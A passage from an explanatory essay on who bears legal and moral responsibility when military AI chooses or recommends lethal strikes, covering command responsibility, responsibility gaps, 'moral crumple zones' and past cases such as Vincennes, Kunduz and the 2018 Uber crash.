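- Machines might waste soldiers' lives. They treat this largely as a question of performance, which results in battle could answer.
- An AI that sends people to die uses them merely as tools, which is wrong on Immanuel Kant's view of ethics. They reply that human commanders sometimes do much the same, and that soldiers accept this when they enlist.
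- People are not free if they live under a power that doesn't have to give them reasons. They note that soldiers already live under the largely arbitrary power of their superiors.

The replies show that these problems also exist in human armies, but a soldier can at least complain about a human commander, and a court can try one. Sparrow and Henschke admit that it still seems wrong to give machines the authority to send people to their deaths. They also point out that if the objections rule out machines giving people orders, it is hard to see why machines may kill people.

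The forecast is uncertain. In Ukraine, infantry still do much of the physical work that robots can't, as Sparrow and Henschke would expect. But when Russian command posts steer small groups of soldiers by radio, people give the directions. Soldiers may also resist being directed by machines. Hepworth and colleagues cite a study in which American cadets were more willing to deploy in a team where people directed robots than in one where a machine gave the directions.

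The law on following orders assumes that a person gave them. The statute of the International Criminal Court allows a narrow defense for someone who had a legal duty to obey a superior, did not know the order was unlawful, and received an order that was not obviously unlawful. A soldier who fired because a headset marked someone as a threat could not easily use this defense, since a headset is not a superior. Sparrow and Henschke expect the law to assign responsibility for a machine's decisions to someone further up the chain of command.

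### Command responsibility

Commanders who order an attack on civilians are directly guilty of a war crime. Command responsibility is a separate rule that makes them liable for crimes their subordinates commit. It appears in Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, which The Cove treats as a legal basis for accountability in AI-assisted strikes. Prosecutors generally have to prove three things:

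- the commander had effective control over the people who committed the crime;
- the commander knew about the crime or had reason to know;
- the commander failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it or to punish those responsible.

Command responsibility is hard to apply when no person committed a crime. Suppose a drone swarm follows a tank into a village and kills a family. The drones are not subordinates who can break the law, and the commander can't punish them. Prosecutors would have to show that the commander was directly guilty of launching an unlawful attack, or that a human subordinate was. According to Just Security, it is unclear whether, or how, the commander who approved the original target would be responsible.

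Intent is a further obstacle. An honest mistake about a target, even a careless one, is not normally a war crime. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness (knowingly taking an unjustified risk) is enough. The commander would be in a worse position if test reports had warned that the drones kept searching for targets after a formation broke up. An officer could try to avoid such knowledge, but the phrase "had reason to know" is partly meant to prevent this.

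A court would also compare the commander with a reasonable one in the same position. The Cove criticizes published Australian doctrine for not setting out what a reasonable commander should do with an AI recommendation that someone else's software produced. Without such a standard, an officer can't be sure how much care is enough to avoid liability, and one who was careless can argue that no rule required more.

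### Too little blame, or blame for the wrong person

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" that opens when a machine learns to act in ways its makers and users can't predict. Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in "Killer Robots" (2007). He argued that the programmers may have warned buyers that the weapon could make mistakes, that the commander didn't choose the target, and that punishing the machine makes no sense because it can't suffer or understand what it did. He concluded that nobody could fairly be blamed, so using such a weapon would be wrong.

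Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, describe a related gap, in which legal and moral responsibility fall on different people. They think agents that manage battles make this more likely, because interactions between the parts of a complex system can produce behavior that nobody programmed.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, pointed out that people often get the blame even when they had little control. In "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), she compared them to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator nearest an accident takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organization behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room went out when the system signaled a valve to close, although the valve had stuck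 open. Many accounts blamed the operators, who had misread a badly designed panel.

A later civilian case also shows why it can be hard to tell whether an operator is being blamed fairly or used as a crumple zone. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The software had failed to classify her correctly, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the software was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking down at a phone. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. Vasquez neglected a duty to watch the road, but Uber had designed a job that was mostly watching a car drive itself, which people do badly, and no court convicted anyone for that design.

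A human check can therefore be useful to an institution even if it prevents few mistakes, because it always leaves someone to blame. Bode (2026) told a UN meeting on military AI that the latest draft rules on autonomous weapons seem designed to stop human control from becoming "nominal," meaning that people only appear to exercise it. An operator with nominal control could easily become a crumple zone.

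### Who has been punished

Public cases in which a military punished someone over a strike that AI chose or recommended are hard to find. Older cases involved automated tracking, identification or aiming, and their outcomes varied.

| Case | What the automated system did | What happened to the people |
|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes shoots down an Iranian airliner, 1988 | Tracked the plane correctly, but the crew misread the situation | No one was punished, and the captain later received a medal for his time in command |
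| US fighters shoot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq, 1994 | Electronic identification failed to mark the helicopters as friendly | A court-martial acquitted an officer on a radar plane, and the Air Force dropped charges against a pilot |
| US gunship attacks a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, 2015 | Aimed the sensors at an empty field instead of the intended building | Sixteen people received administrative punishments, but none faced criminal charges |
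| US missiles hit the school in Minab, 2026 | Helped generate and prioritize targets in the campaign | The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November |

The helicopter case comes closest to a moral crumple zone. Twenty-six people died after failures by the fighter pilots, the radar plane's crew and the organizations that were supposed to coordinate Army and Air Force flights. Captain Jim Wang, who supervised controllers on the radar plane, was the only person to face a court-martial. The Air Force later took administrative action against several other officers.

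At Kunduz, the gunship had moved away from its usual flight path to avoid a possible missile, which threw off its targeting system. The crew saw that the system was pointing at a field, so they looked for a building that matched the description they had and picked the hospital. When the aircraft moved back, the system pointed at the correct building, but the crew kept to their choice. At least 42 people died. US Central Command said in 2016 that this was not a war crime because nobody had known the building was a hospital. The punishments included removal from command and letters of reprimand, and reached as high as a general.

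The British inquiry into the Patriot shootdown of 2003 found many of the causes in the software, training and equipment. Identifying such causes is fairer to a crew than blaming them for everything, but it can mean that nobody in particular answers for the deaths.

Without the findings on Minab, the public can't tell whether the Pentagon has disciplined anyone or, if it has, whether that included the people who ignored warnings about old intelligence. Militaries can act faster. Israel dismissed two officers within four days of its drone strikes on World Central Kitchen aid workers in April 2024, although a fast investigation isn't necessarily thorough.

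People who refuse to trust a machine can also face consequences. Stanislav Petrov later said he was reprimanded for failing to keep his logbook up to date during the false alarm.

### Is someone always responsible?

Hepworth and colleagues reject the idea of a responsibility gap. People designed the weapon, bought it and decided to deploy it, so "a chain of responsibility is always present." This is a good answer to the claim that a machine acted alone. By the same reasoning, senior officers can't excuse themselves by pointing out that software chose the target.

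A list of people who contributed to a strike doesn't show who was at fault. In the Minab case, the list could run from whoever first recorded the building as military to the person who approved the target. Each may have done something wrong without committing a crime. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. It existed long before AI, but software adds suppliers and developers to the list and can make each person's contribution harder to trace.

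The chain also doesn't settle how to divide the blame. A commander who drew a careful search area deserves less blame than one who sent drones into a crowded town, even if both attacks kill the same number of people by mistake. If the law held the commander responsible for every result, grieving families would have someone to hold accountable, but the commander could take the blame for a faulty weapon.

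A state can pay compensation for what its forces do without proving that any individual was guilty. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on the Iranian airliner, without admitting legal liability. Such payments can help families, but they don't by themselves identify the mistake or prevent another.

Armed forces could make blame easier to assign by recording, before launch, who chose each limit, what that person knew and who could still stop the attack. Investigators could then ask the officer who drew the search area why it included a village, and the supplier why an update had changed what the software recognized as a tank. The operator who launched the weapon would have to answer only for what an operator could have known and done.
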